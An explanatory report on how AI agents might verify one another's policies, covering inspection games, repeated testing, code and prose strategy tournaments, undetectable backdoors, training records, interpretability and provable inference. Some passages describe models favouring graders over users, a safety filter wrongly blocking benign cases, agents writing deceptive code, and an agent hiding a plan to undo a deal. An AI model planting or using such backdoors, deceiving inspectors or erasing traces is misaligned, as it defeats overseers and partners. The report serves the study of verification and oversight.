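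The theorem also assumes that the simulation is perfectly reliable and covers every part of the AI. As with other kinds of inspection, the AI must not react to the simulation, and Bobble must not change it afterwards.

Imperfect simulation can still help Alice. Suppose her $7,000 buys an inspection that flags 90% of dishonest AIs and 10% of honest ones. The same kind of calculation gives an equilibrium in which she inspects about 94% of the time and about 10% of AIs are dishonest. Alice gains about $12,200 and Bobble about $22,600. The detection rate must still be at least 85%, the same minimum as when Alice inspected every assistant for free.

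### AIs that choose at random

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* studies the case in which simulating an AI reveals only the probabilities of its actions, which can happen when the AI uses random numbers that Alice cannot predict. In rock-paper-scissors against an AI that picks at random, Alice would win every time if she could predict its action, but she gains nothing from learning only that each action has a probability of one third.

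In Alice's game, cooperation is no longer an equilibrium if simulating the AI tells her only the probability that it will be honest. Suppose Bobble replaces an AI that is always honest with one that is honest 99% of the time. If Alice simulates it, she will still hand over her savings, because she expects to gain $23,750. Bobble's average rises from $25,000 to $26,250, so it makes the change. The same reasoning applies to further reductions until the AI is honest only 80% of the time, when Alice's expected gain from trusting it is zero. She then couldn't recover the $7,000 cost of a simulation, so she doesn't simulate. Bobble would cheat if she trusted blindly, so she walks away.

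The paper proves that in any game where the AI sees the simulator's move before choosing its own, this kind of simulation cannot produce an equilibrium that is better for both players. The AI can treat the simulator as badly as possible after every move except one, and make that one only just worth choosing.

Cooperation can survive if Alice has a safer way to trust the AI. In the paper's example, she could register her business in a place with higher taxes but more secure banks. The payoffs, again in thousands of dollars, differ slightly from those of the first game.

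| | AI is honest | AI steals |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The AI cannot tell full trust from partial trust. Bobble again has a reason to make it less honest, but only until it is honest 75/85 of the time, or about 88%. Below that, Alice does better by switching to partial trust, and Bobble loses more from her switch than it gains by stealing more often. At 88%, Alice still gains an average of $5,900 before the cost of simulating, so she has a gain to protect.

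If simulation costs $2,000, then in equilibrium Bobble sends this mostly honest AI 92% of the time and one that always steals 8% of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust. On average, she gains about $3,400 and Bobble gains about $17,200.

For this to work, partial trust must offer a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust. Here the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. Entrusting the AI with half as much money would not help, because it would halve both the gain and the loss, leaving the ratio unchanged. Bobble must also value full trust enough not to settle for partial trust.

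Learning the probabilities can also help when the players must agree on a project as well as trust each other. Bobble might usually send an AI that works on the project Alice prefers, but sometimes one that works on another. Alice then has a reason to simulate even if the AI is only just trustworthy, since a mismatch would hurt both players. In a third type of game, cooperation depends on the AI keeping a random password secret. Predicting the AI's exact action would reveal the password, but learning the probabilities would not.

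### Tests that show only a sample

If Alice runs an AI that uses fresh random numbers each time, she sees what it did in that run, but she doesn't learn its exact probabilities or what it will do in the actual deal. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) considers an AI that handles a user's savings after the user has simulated it once. The AI gets nothing if the user catches it stealing in the simulation. It cannot tell the simulation from the actual deal, so it must steal with the same probability in both.

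A single test of this kind would not protect Alice. With the payoffs of the first game, Bobble does best with an AI that steals 40% of the time. This AI passes the test 60% of the time, and Alice then loses $25,000 on average by trusting it.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies what happens when the user can run more tests, wiping the AI's memory after each one. The table applies this method to Alice's game. It assumes the tests are free and that Alice has committed to trusting only an AI that passes all of them.

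| Number of tests | Best rate of stealing for Bobble | Chance of passing every test | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | −$15,000 |
| 2 | 20% | 64% | 0 |
| 3 | 10% | 73% | $9,100 |
| 4 | 4% | 85% | $17,000 |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | $25,000 |

Five tests are enough because the extra $125,000 Bobble would earn by stealing is five times the $25,000 it would lose by failing. Raising the rate of stealing from zero to 1% gains Bobble an average of $1,250 if Alice trusts the AI, but adds a chance of about 5% that it fails a test and earns nothing. Alice has to keep to her rule even if she believes that an AI that failed once rarely steals. She could also deter Bobble by committing to reject any AI that ever steals, if she could learn the probabilities.

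In Chen and colleagues' model, the user doesn't know whether the AI shares her goals. Testing can screen out a misaligned AI, or make it behave well often enough to be worth using. With enough tests, a user who can commit to a rule achieves whichever of these two results is better for her.

If the user cannot commit to a policy in advance, testing can still screen out misaligned AIs, but she cannot benefit from using it to make them behave well. She would use a misaligned AI even after it failed a test if it behaved well enough to be worth using, so it would have no reason to behave well. If the AI remembers earlier tests, she can keep it uncertain by running a random number of them, but without commitment she does no better than if she never tested.

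These results depend on the AI being unable to tell tests from real deals. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) also considers this condition essential, and *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) expects it to become harder to meet.

### When both sides simulate

The dataset exchange needs inspection on both sides. Oesterheld's programs provide this by running each other and copying the result. The follow-up paper on randomisation notes that work on mutual simulation usually assumes simulation is free. If each run costs even a little, two of these programs are no longer in equilibrium. Firm A could submit a program that always cooperates, still receive good data and save the cost of simulating, which is the same temptation that leads Alice to trust blindly. But firm B would then gain by cheating.

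Cooper and colleagues prove that when simulation is free and programs share random numbers, programs that simulate each other can support any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, some of these outcomes are unreachable in certain games. All of them remain reachable in the dataset exchange, because each firm's choice changes both payoffs by fixed amounts, whatever the other firm does.

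### Committing to inspect

Alice would do better if she could commit to simulating slightly more than 5/6 of the time, because Bobble would then do best by always being honest. At $7,000 per simulation, she would gain about $19,200 on average, instead of $16,250.

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an inspector who makes this kind of commitment, such as a benefits agency that decides in advance how often to check each type of claim. They prove that cheaper audits and heavier penalties can only help the agency and social welfare, even if the applicants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the agency.

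Without commitment, a heavier penalty may not reduce cheating. Suppose Bobble must forfeit a $50,000 deposit to a third party whenever a simulation reveals a dishonest AI. Alice now needs to simulate only 62.5% of the time to leave Bobble indifferent between honesty and cheating. But her payoffs are unchanged, so the share of dishonest AIs is still 7%. Because she simulates less often, her chance of losing her savings rises from 1.2% to 2.6%.

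Economists call this the paradox of penalties. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same pattern in a model of one AI auditing another. They also cite laboratory experiments in which heavier penalties reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but deterred cheating more than the theory predicts.

### Who pays?

Bobble may have a reason to help pay for its own inspection. Suppose a simulation costs $30,000, too much for Alice. If Bobble contributes $11,000 to each one, her share falls to $19,000 and a deal becomes possible. Alice simulates 5/6 of the time, so Bobble pays about $9,200 on average and keeps about $15,800 of its $25,000. Bobble has less reason to contribute when Alice's cost is already below $20,000, since it then earns $25,000 in the mixed equilibrium without contributing.

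Even then, Bobble might subsidise the simulation to rule out the equilibrium in which no deal is made. If it covers the $7,000 cost and adds a small reward, Alice always simulates, and Bobble keeps nearly $18,000. But according to the paper on randomisation, a subsidy may not make inspection truly free, because Alice would be tempted to analyse the AI less carefully and keep some of the money. Bobble could also lower the cost of inspection by making its AI easier to understand, although sharing the code may expose trade secrets.

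Alice could instead hire an inspector and reward it for catching dishonest AIs. Agarwal and colleagues note that a separately paid inspector can restore the commitment Alice lacks, but may collude with the party it inspects. The inspector may also stop looking. They trained two copies of a small coding model, one to write programs and the other, the auditor, to write tests that expose bugs. Either could decline a task. Partway through a run with fixed rewards, the auditor was declining 99.7% of the time, because correct programs had become common enough that looking for bugs was no longer worthwhile. Yet about 60% of the program writer's responses were still faulty programs at the end of the run.

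In another run, a controller kept changing the rewards, and the share of faulty programs fell from 62% to 29%, partly because the model declined more tasks it would probably have failed. Agarwal and colleagues also propose having a separate judge check a random share of the programs the auditor did not flag, so that an auditor cannot hide errors by never flagging anything.

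## Do AI agents that can read each other's strategies cooperate in experiments?

Agents that can read each other's strategies often cooperate in experiments, but nearly all the evidence comes from strategies that are short pieces of code or prose. Programs that hobbyists wrote in 2013 mostly failed to predict what their opponents would do. Language models read strategies much better, and conditional cooperators do well when a language model does the reading. However, several of the experiments also let agents meet repeatedly, which can produce cooperation even among agents that can't read each other's strategies.

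### Tournaments of programs that could read each other

In 2013, members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, submitted 21 programs to a tournament of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program played every other program once, and had ten seconds to read its opponent's source code and choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* reports that the three highest scorers ignored the code and chose at random, with the winner more likely to defect than cooperate.

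Luck had a large effect on this ranking. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 points. When a participant reran the tournament 100 times, the three random programs fell to third, sixth and seventh place on average. This more reliable ranking is even less encouraging for cooperation than the original. Its leader cooperated only with the three programs that always cooperated, and its runner-up had defected against everyone in the original tournament.

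Many entrants tried to predict their opponent by running its code, but this did not work against programs that chose at random, because one run does not show what they will do on the next. The program that led the rerun waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that ran it twice would run out of time. Another program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that itself ran code. Searching an opponent's code for clues was no more reliable. One program cooperated with the habitual defector because the defector's code contained the word "quine", a term for a program that prints its own text.

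There were also few conditional cooperators. The habitual defector was meant to copy its opponent's behaviour, and its designer had expected more programs like it. Gauthier's constrained maximizers have the same difficulty when they are rare. Other designers had prepared for sophisticated opponents but faced many simple ones.

Glass (2026) notes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that a successor tournament in 2014 gave programs a built-in way to simulate their opponents. Eleven programs played a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. In 963 of 1,000 runs, the same three programs tied for first place after cooperating with one another throughout the final. Each of the three simulated its opponent to check whether the opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if so.

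Repeated rounds probably explain most of this success. A program that plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, can sustain cooperation without reading the opponent's strategy. The designer of one of the winners thought plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well. Simulation helped mainly with the last round, when tit-for-tat has no later move to punish a defection. A program that could predict a defection there could respond to it in advance.

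### How well can language models predict what code will do?

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested language models on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model read a program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to check the prediction.

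The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It still reached 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by their labels. Mistral Small, a weaker model, improved from 40% to 80% when it reasoned step by step before answering. The models did worse on programs that use randomness, which also caused problems for the simulators in 2013.

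An accuracy of 88% does not give separate detection and false-alarm rates. If the model made each kind of error 12% of the time, its detection rate would exceed its false-alarm rate by 76 percentage points, well above the 33 points that the dataset exchange requires. The model would still be far too inaccurate for a deal in which the possible loss is 100 times the gain. Newer models would probably score higher on the same test.

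The test also cannot distinguish a program that cooperates with everyone from one that cooperates only if its opponent does, because both would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates.

### Language models that write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi-K2, an open-weight language model, write programs to play against each other. The programs played a ten-round repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid where coins appear in each player's colour. A player gains a point for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses two points when the opponent collects one. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

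Each pair of agents played ten matches. Between matches, each agent could see its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. During a match, each program could read the other's current code. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

GPT-4o classified the programs. The agents told to deceive made the most attempts to exploit weaknesses in the opponent's code, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead. The agents that had to avoid deception mostly wrote defences. After the first match, more than 90% of new programs reacted to the opponent's previous one.

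The deceptive agents moderately exploited the cooperative agents but did not score substantially more than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate populations in which successful types of agent become more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could form a stable population. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both.

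It is hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from reading code. Programs examined their opponent's code much less after the first match. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, settling on versions of tit-for-tat that respond only to past moves. Such programs can cooperate without reading each other's code, and the main experiments did not include agents that could not see it.

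### Strategies written in prose

Glass removes the repetition and replaces code with prose. Each player's strategy is a short document, and a language model reads both documents and works out which action the first player's strategy requires. In the dictator game, one player alone decides how to divide a sum of money. Glass's dictator has 60 units and can either share them equally or keep them all.

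Glass values an amount v at ln(1 + v), so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the other player's by 3.43. Every strategy played both roles against all nine strategies, including itself. Together, the two roles amount to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating gives the other player about five times what the cooperator loses, compared with three times in the dataset exchange.

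| Strategy | When it shares | Shares with | Receives shares from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the other would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the other is cooperative but not too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | If the other would share with an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | If the other shows reciprocal cooperation | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
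| Anti-exploiter | If the other seems cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | If copies of the other would share among themselves | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | If the other's choices depend on its partner in a non-trivial way | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

All seven conditional strategies scored higher than the two unconditional ones, Selfish and Generous. Selfish did badly because only Generous shared with it. Generous did badly because Selfish and three of the conditional strategies took from it.

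Conditional cooperators sometimes took from strategies that shared with them. The cooperation coalition came second although it shared with only three strategies, including itself. It took from strategies that were too soft on exploiters by its criteria, and most of them still shared with it. Chivalry did not, because it takes from anyone who would take from an unconditional cooperator. The two strategies therefore took from each other, although both share with cooperators and punish exploiters. They could read each other correctly, but they had different rules for how to treat a third player.

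Glass also varied the payoffs while keeping the 81 decisions fixed, and calculated which strategies would become common if authors favoured those that scored well. Conditional cooperators dominated whenever two players gained more by sharing with each other than by taking from each other. That condition covers a broad range of payoffs, but Glass acknowledges that the result depends on which nine strategies were in the tournament.

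### Being read correctly

An agent's score in this game depends heavily on whether others understand its strategy, a property Glass calls legibility. If a cooperative agent mistakes an exploiter for a cooperator and shares with it, the cooperative agent's score falls by 0.68. If another player mistakes the cooperative agent for an exploiter and takes from it, its score falls by 3.43, about five times as much. An author may therefore gain more by making a strategy easy to understand than by improving how it judges others.

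Proof-searching programs also need to be able to read their partner's code, and they may fail to recognise a harmless rewrite of code they would otherwise cooperate with. A language model can recognise the same policy in different words, but it sometimes misclassifies a policy.

To see how often readings differ, Glass had two more models judge the 81 cases that Claude Opus 4.6 had originally decided. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of Opus's decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 78, although Fable's safety filters wrongly blocked eight cases, which a fallback model then handled. The five cases on which the models disagreed were borderline, such as whether Anti-exploiter is soft enough on exploiters for the cooperation coalition to punish it.

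The check shows that the models interpret these documents consistently, but it does not provide a detection rate for real agents. In Glass's game, the interpreter both reads and carries out each strategy, so an author cannot publish one strategy and follow another, and there are no disguised defectors to miss. The documents were also short and clear, about 500 words for all nine, and the rules banned secret handshakes between strategies.

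The interpreter also decides cases that the documents leave open. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, each will share if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent outcomes. Proof-searching programs reach cooperation here through Löb's theorem. Glass's interpreter chose sharing because it reasoned that strategies in the tradition of tit-for-tat are cooperative. Glass attributes this outcome to the interpreter, not to the strategies. Two real agents that each used a more suspicious interpreter might both take.

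### Comparison with reputation, repetition and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several other ways of helping language models cooperate. Six models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a three-player Public Goods game. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

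| Mechanism | How it works | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | One game with no additions | 7% |
| Reputation, longer history | Players change partners and see their partner's past games, and those of its past partners | 23% |
| Reputation, shorter history | Players change partners and see only their partner's past games | 32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again with 80% probability after each round | 59% |
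| Mediation | Players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public | 70% |
| Contracts | Players agree to binding payments that depend on their actions | 80% |

Mediation is the closest of these to a readable strategy. Each model proposes a plan for the mediator, and the models vote on the proposals. Each then decides whether to let the mediator act for it under the winning plan. A plan might be to cooperate if everyone delegates and to defect otherwise, which is the kind of conditional commitment that Dafoe and colleagues hoped AI agents could make. However, the models see the mediator's plan but not each other's policies, and they have to trust the mediator to follow it.

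Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, so the differences came from how the models used them. With mediation, GPT-4o obtained 24% of the possible gain, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash each obtained at least 85%. In simulated populations that shifted towards better-scoring models, repetition, mediation and contracts all reached about 99% or more.

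The models cooperated less when they saw the longer history, possibly because they handled that much information poorly. When explaining their decisions, they almost never mentioned making their own strategy easy for others to understand, although most of these mechanisms gave them little reason to.

Tewolde and colleagues did not test games in which players read each other's source code. Glass suggests adding readable strategies to the comparison, and thinks models that defect against an opaque opponent may cooperate conditionally once they can read its policy. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) offers some support for this, since six of nine models switched from defecting to cooperating when the reported similarity between the players reached somewhere between 60% and 80%.

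### From readable text to network weights

In the code tournaments and in Glass's game, the text that players read fully determines what the other player will do. A neural network's weights are much harder for another agent to read. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call this a "representational bottleneck". A network that took all of another network's weights as input would need to be very large, and the other network would then have to grow to read it. Identical policies can also look different, because rearranging a network's units changes the order of its weights but not its output.

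Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by having a language model, o4-mini, write each agent's policy as code. The model reads the partner's program, writes a response, and revises it after seeing error messages and payoffs. In three small games where both players always receive the same payoff, the programs quickly found the best outcome, even in a game where each player could lose 30 points for a mismatch. In a more complicated task, where two agents gather food together on a grid, performance was unstable from one revision to the next. The results show that programs can coordinate, but they don't show whether the programs can be trusted, because an agent could not gain by betraying its partner in any of these games.

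The approach does suggest how an agent with unreadable weights might still make a readable commitment. It could write a short program, publish it and let the program make the decision. The partner would need to understand only the program and know that the agent could not overrule it. This would work best for decisions that are simple enough to write down. In the dataset exchange, a program could release firm A's file only if firm B's program released one too. But the file might be worthless, because its accuracy depends on earlier work, probably done by a neural network.

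If the network makes the decision itself, a published strategy is only a claim about what the network will do. Anyone could attach Mirror's document to an agent that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues expect greater transparency to make frontier language models cooperate more, as it did with their small programs, but none of these experiments involved agents inspecting each other's weights. Glass points out that outside the game, a reader would have to work out an AI's strategy from behavioural tests, interpretability and simulation, and that the AI may be optimising for how it appears under those tests.

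## What can weights, training records and audits reveal about an AI's policy?

An inspector with a copy of a model's weights can test how the model responds to any input they think to try. Training records and interpretability add evidence about why it responds that way. Even with all of these, the inspector can miss behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. The agent that makes the deal may also differ from the one they inspected.

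### Shared weights

If firm B gives firm A a copy of the model behind B's agent in the dataset exchange, A can run as many trial exchanges as it likes, changing one detail at a time and starting over after each trial.

Trials can reveal fairly rare cheating. If B's agent would cheat in 1% of exchanges like the ones A stages, A has a 95% chance of seeing it cheat at least once in 300 trials. But A can't tell from the weights which inputs the agent will receive in the actual deal. Those inputs include B's instructions, the messages so far and any documents the agent has looked up. Twenty details with two possible values each allow more than a million different inputs, and an agent might cheat on only one of them.

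The firms could make the problem smaller by limiting what their agents see. If each agent received only a form with ten yes-or-no fields, A could run B's model on all 1,024 possible forms and learn its whole policy for that deal. This would work only for simple deals, and A would have to know that B's agent received nothing else.

### Undetectable backdoors

A firm that wanted to hide a defection could tie it to an input that nobody else would try. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is possible. In its example, a bank pays a company called Snoogle to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into approved and rejected. Snoogle builds in a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key reverse a decision by changing the application very slightly. Snoogle can then sell applicants advice on altering the last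 few digits of the amount they ask for. The bank checks the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back, but this test misses the backdoor because applications that trigger it almost never turn up by chance.

One version of the theorem applies to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Snoogle's altered model checks whether the fine details of an application contain a valid signature. If they do, the model gives the answer Snoogle wants, and otherwise it gives the original model's answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two models differ, and cryptographers believe that is infeasible. Seeing some doctored applications would not help the bank make a new one.

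This guarantee holds only against an inspector with black-box access. Someone who could read the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

The other version holds even if the bank has full access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The paper proves this for two simple kinds of model. One, random Fourier features, compares each input with many randomly chosen waves and learns how much each wave should count. Snoogle trains this model honestly on the agreed data but rigs the choice of waves. The waves look random, but all have a hidden relation to one secret direction. Shifting an input slightly in that direction flips the sign of every wave, which reverses the decision.

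The bank would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem to tell rigged waves from random ones. Cryptographers think this is infeasible, because an efficient solution would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof for the other kind of model, a neural network with a single hidden layer, relies on the difficulty of finding a large group of points in a random network that all connect to one another. Both proofs assume that the inspector has realistic computing power, because an inspector with unlimited computing power could find the backdoor.

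The proofs for full access do not cover large language models, which have many layers and are trained differently. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open how far it extends to other training methods. It also concerns backdoors that a trainer plants on purpose, not models that learn to cheat by themselves. Still, it shows that an inspector with every file may be unable to predict what a model will do. If firm B's agent had such a backdoor, B could let A examine everything, then add the key to the agent's instructions on the day of the deal. This is what Duclaux and colleagues call an undetectable deviation, at least for any inspector with realistic resources.

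A partner that cannot find a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider training the model a little further, but show that backdoors based on signatures can survive this. They also consider adding random noise to every input, which can mask the secret change that triggers the backdoor. This can work only if the user knows roughly how large that change might be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites later work by Goldwasser and others (2025) on removing backdoors without detecting them.

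### Training records

Training records are most useful when they reveal a bad incentive. If firm B rewarded its agent for profit and never penalised it for sending worthless files, A has good reason to be suspicious, even if the agent behaves well in trials.

Good training incentives are weaker evidence, because the same rewards can produce different policies. Suppose B rewarded its agent for sending accurate data, and someone checked every file during training. The agent may have learned to send accurate data always, or only when someone is likely to check. Both policies earn the same reward in training and differ only in a deal where checks are unlikely.

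Research on real models suggests this is a practical problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for outputs that a grader scores highly. As this training continued, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions. A could not have learned from the written reward rules how strong this tendency had become.

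Training data can also mislead an inspector. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Can a developer prove how it trained a model?

Firm B could also provide incomplete or invented records. The most direct check is for Firm A to repeat the training. If it has the data, the code, the starting weights and the random numbers, it can see whether the same model comes out. This takes about as much computation as the original training.

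A can use less computation by repeating only parts of the training. Suppose B saved its model at 1,000 points during training, and A reruns 50 of the stretches between them, chosen at random. A would have an over 99% chance of catching at least one falsified stretch if B had falsified a tenth of them, but only a 5% chance if B had falsified just one. Reruns on different chips can also give slightly different numbers because of rounding, so A has to allow small discrepancies, and B might hide small changes among them.

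B could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed training program correctly, which A can check with much less work than repeating the training. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this as a defence against their own backdoors, which are planted entirely through the choice of random numbers, so the proof has to cover that choice. They suggest three ways to do this: A supplies the random numbers, B proves that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of which must be honest, generate them together.

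Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues think a more serious limitation is that the method suits only clients who know exactly which training program to run and just need someone with enough computers to run it. If the trainer designs the program, a proof shows only that it followed its own design. AI developers normally design their own training, so firm A would still have to judge whether firm B's methods were likely to produce an honest agent.

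### Does interpreting an agent make its bargaining predictable?

Interpretability might let an inspector skip some of this work by finding out what an agent wants or believes. For example, an inspector might conclude that an agent aims to maximise its owner's profit, or that it thinks its partner cannot check a file before paying. Even if such a conclusion is correct, it may not be enough to predict what the agent will do.

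In the dataset exchange, an agent that cares only about its owner's profit will decide whether to cheat based on how likely it thinks its partner is to notice. To predict its choice, A has to know the agent's goal and this belief, and that the agent acts on them consistently. The belief may change when the agent reads B's instructions or A's first message.

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Leskelä doubts that interpretability will be enough. The essay defines an agent's commitment ability as its ability to give others an accurate picture of what it will do. Leskelä thinks advanced AI may be as messy and opaque as the human brain, whereas early writers on AI safety often imagined elegant systems that could read each other's source code. AI systems might even find it harder than people do to trust one another, because humans share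 an evolutionary history and have adapted to cooperating, while AI systems may come from very different training processes.

Leskelä writes that interpreting an agent's decisions does not seem to make them "simulatable or otherwise verifiable to you in specific bargaining situations". Such verification is especially doubtful if the agent is more capable than the inspector or is trying to deceive it. Splitting an agent into smaller, more readable parts might not help much, because the agent could use trustworthy parts in underhanded ways. An agent could also change something else in the world before redesigning itself to be easy to read. For example, it might set up a second program to undo the deal, then remove every trace of the plan from its own memory.

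Leskelä illustrates how hard it is to read a mind from its wiring with the example of a nematode worm that has only 302 neurons. Scientists still cannot explain most of its behaviour, despite years of effort. One reader replied that the comparison is unfair to AI, because researchers have a map of the worm's connections but not the equivalent of its weights, so they cannot simulate it. Another suggested that two agents unable to interpret each other could still learn a lot by running each other in invented situations where the simulated agent has a chance to betray its partner. A more optimistic reply was that a very capable AI might scrutinise another AI more easily than the other could hide its intentions.

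The reply about the worm seems right, and it weakens the analogy considerably. Simulation also predicts behaviour without an explanation, though it has the usual weaknesses of a trial. The optimistic reply depends on hiding being harder than finding, but the theorem about backdoors shows that hiding can be far easier, at least in simple models with a skilled saboteur. Interpretability may therefore be most useful for guiding trials. If an inspector found signs that an agent tracks whether its partner can check a file, the inspector would know to vary that detail in the trials.

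Leskelä's critics also proposed narrowing what an agent has to prove. An agent could commit in advance, perhaps through a public ledger, to letting one particular neural network make a decision. Even if the agent later modified itself, its partner would need to verify only that network and confirm that the network really makes the decision.

### Is the inspected model the one that acts?

Someone who uses an AI model over the internet usually cannot tell which model replied. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a routing service might have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker might have tampered with the text. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) adds that outside evaluators also cannot confirm that a company's customers get the model the evaluators tested.

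The simplest check uses a hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Firm A could record the hash of firm B's weights when it inspects them, then ask B for the hash again on the day of the deal. But B could report the right hash and run a different model. Harmless updates also change the hash, so if B updates its model every week, A has to inspect it every week or persuade B to keep the inspected version for the deal.

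Hardware attestation makes it harder for B to lie about the hash. A secure chip computes the hash of the software and weights as it loads them, and signs the result with a key its manufacturer installed. A then has to trust the manufacturer instead of B, and trust that the chip can resist tampering by B, which may own the computer and have long, unsupervised access to it.

If A has its own copy of the weights, it can also send the same questions to B's live service and to the copy, and compare the answers statistically. If B's service used a different model for one request in ten, and A could always recognise the difference, thirty questions would expose the switch about 96% of the time. This test works well against a company that is cutting costs but badly against one that is trying to cheat, because B could use the right model for everything except the one deal that matters.

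A cryptographic proof could cover that deal as well. Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare built a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment, a small file that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. The provider then attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it.

Pogorelec reports tests of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Preparing a commitment takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. On one high-end graphics chip, FlashProve generates proofs for about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes around 20 seconds to check. Each chip does about 72 times as much work as it would running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load.

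That overhead would be far too high for most everyday uses, but it hardly matters for a valuable deal that depends on one short decision. It matters more for long tasks. At the same rates, an agent that produced a million tokens would need about two and a half hours of proving on one chip and generate around 18 gigabytes of proofs. The team has proved the protocol sound in Lean, but does not guarantee that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

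None of these methods is enough if it covers only the weights. After A's inspection, B might add a line to its agent's instructions telling it to send this partner last year's file. The weights, the hash and the signature from the chip would stay the same, and B could still prove that the inspected model wrote the reply. The commitment therefore has to cover the instructions as well. It also has to cover the tools, because a file-transfer program could replace the dataset after the agent had chosen the right one.

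Memory is harder to fix in advance, because it changes as the agent works. The firms could agree that each agent starts the deal from a saved copy of its memory that the other firm has inspected, and that neither firm will update its agent until the deal is over. They would also have to keep people from overruling the agents, perhaps with a smart contract. These steps make the inspection more informative but the agent less useful, because it can't learn from recent deals.

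### Trusted intermediaries

Few developers will show their weights, data and tools to everyone who might deal with their agents, but they could let a third party inspect them and report what it finds. Leskelä imagines an AI arbitrator in this role, with far more computing power than the agents it examines. If the agents built the arbitrator together, none of them could easily bias it in secret. But it might cost more than the deals are worth, and even a much more capable system might not understand a very complicated network.

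A less demanding arrangement would be a network of trust. If agent A can read agent B because they share many parts, and B trusts agent C because of their history, then A and C can verify their agreements through B. Each extra link adds a chance of error. If two links are each reliable 90% of the time and fail independently, both are reliable 81% of the time.

At present the intermediaries are people. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. It argues that this misses problems that arise while a company is training a model or using it internally. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every copy in use. An evaluator has to work inside the company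 to see these problems and procedures.

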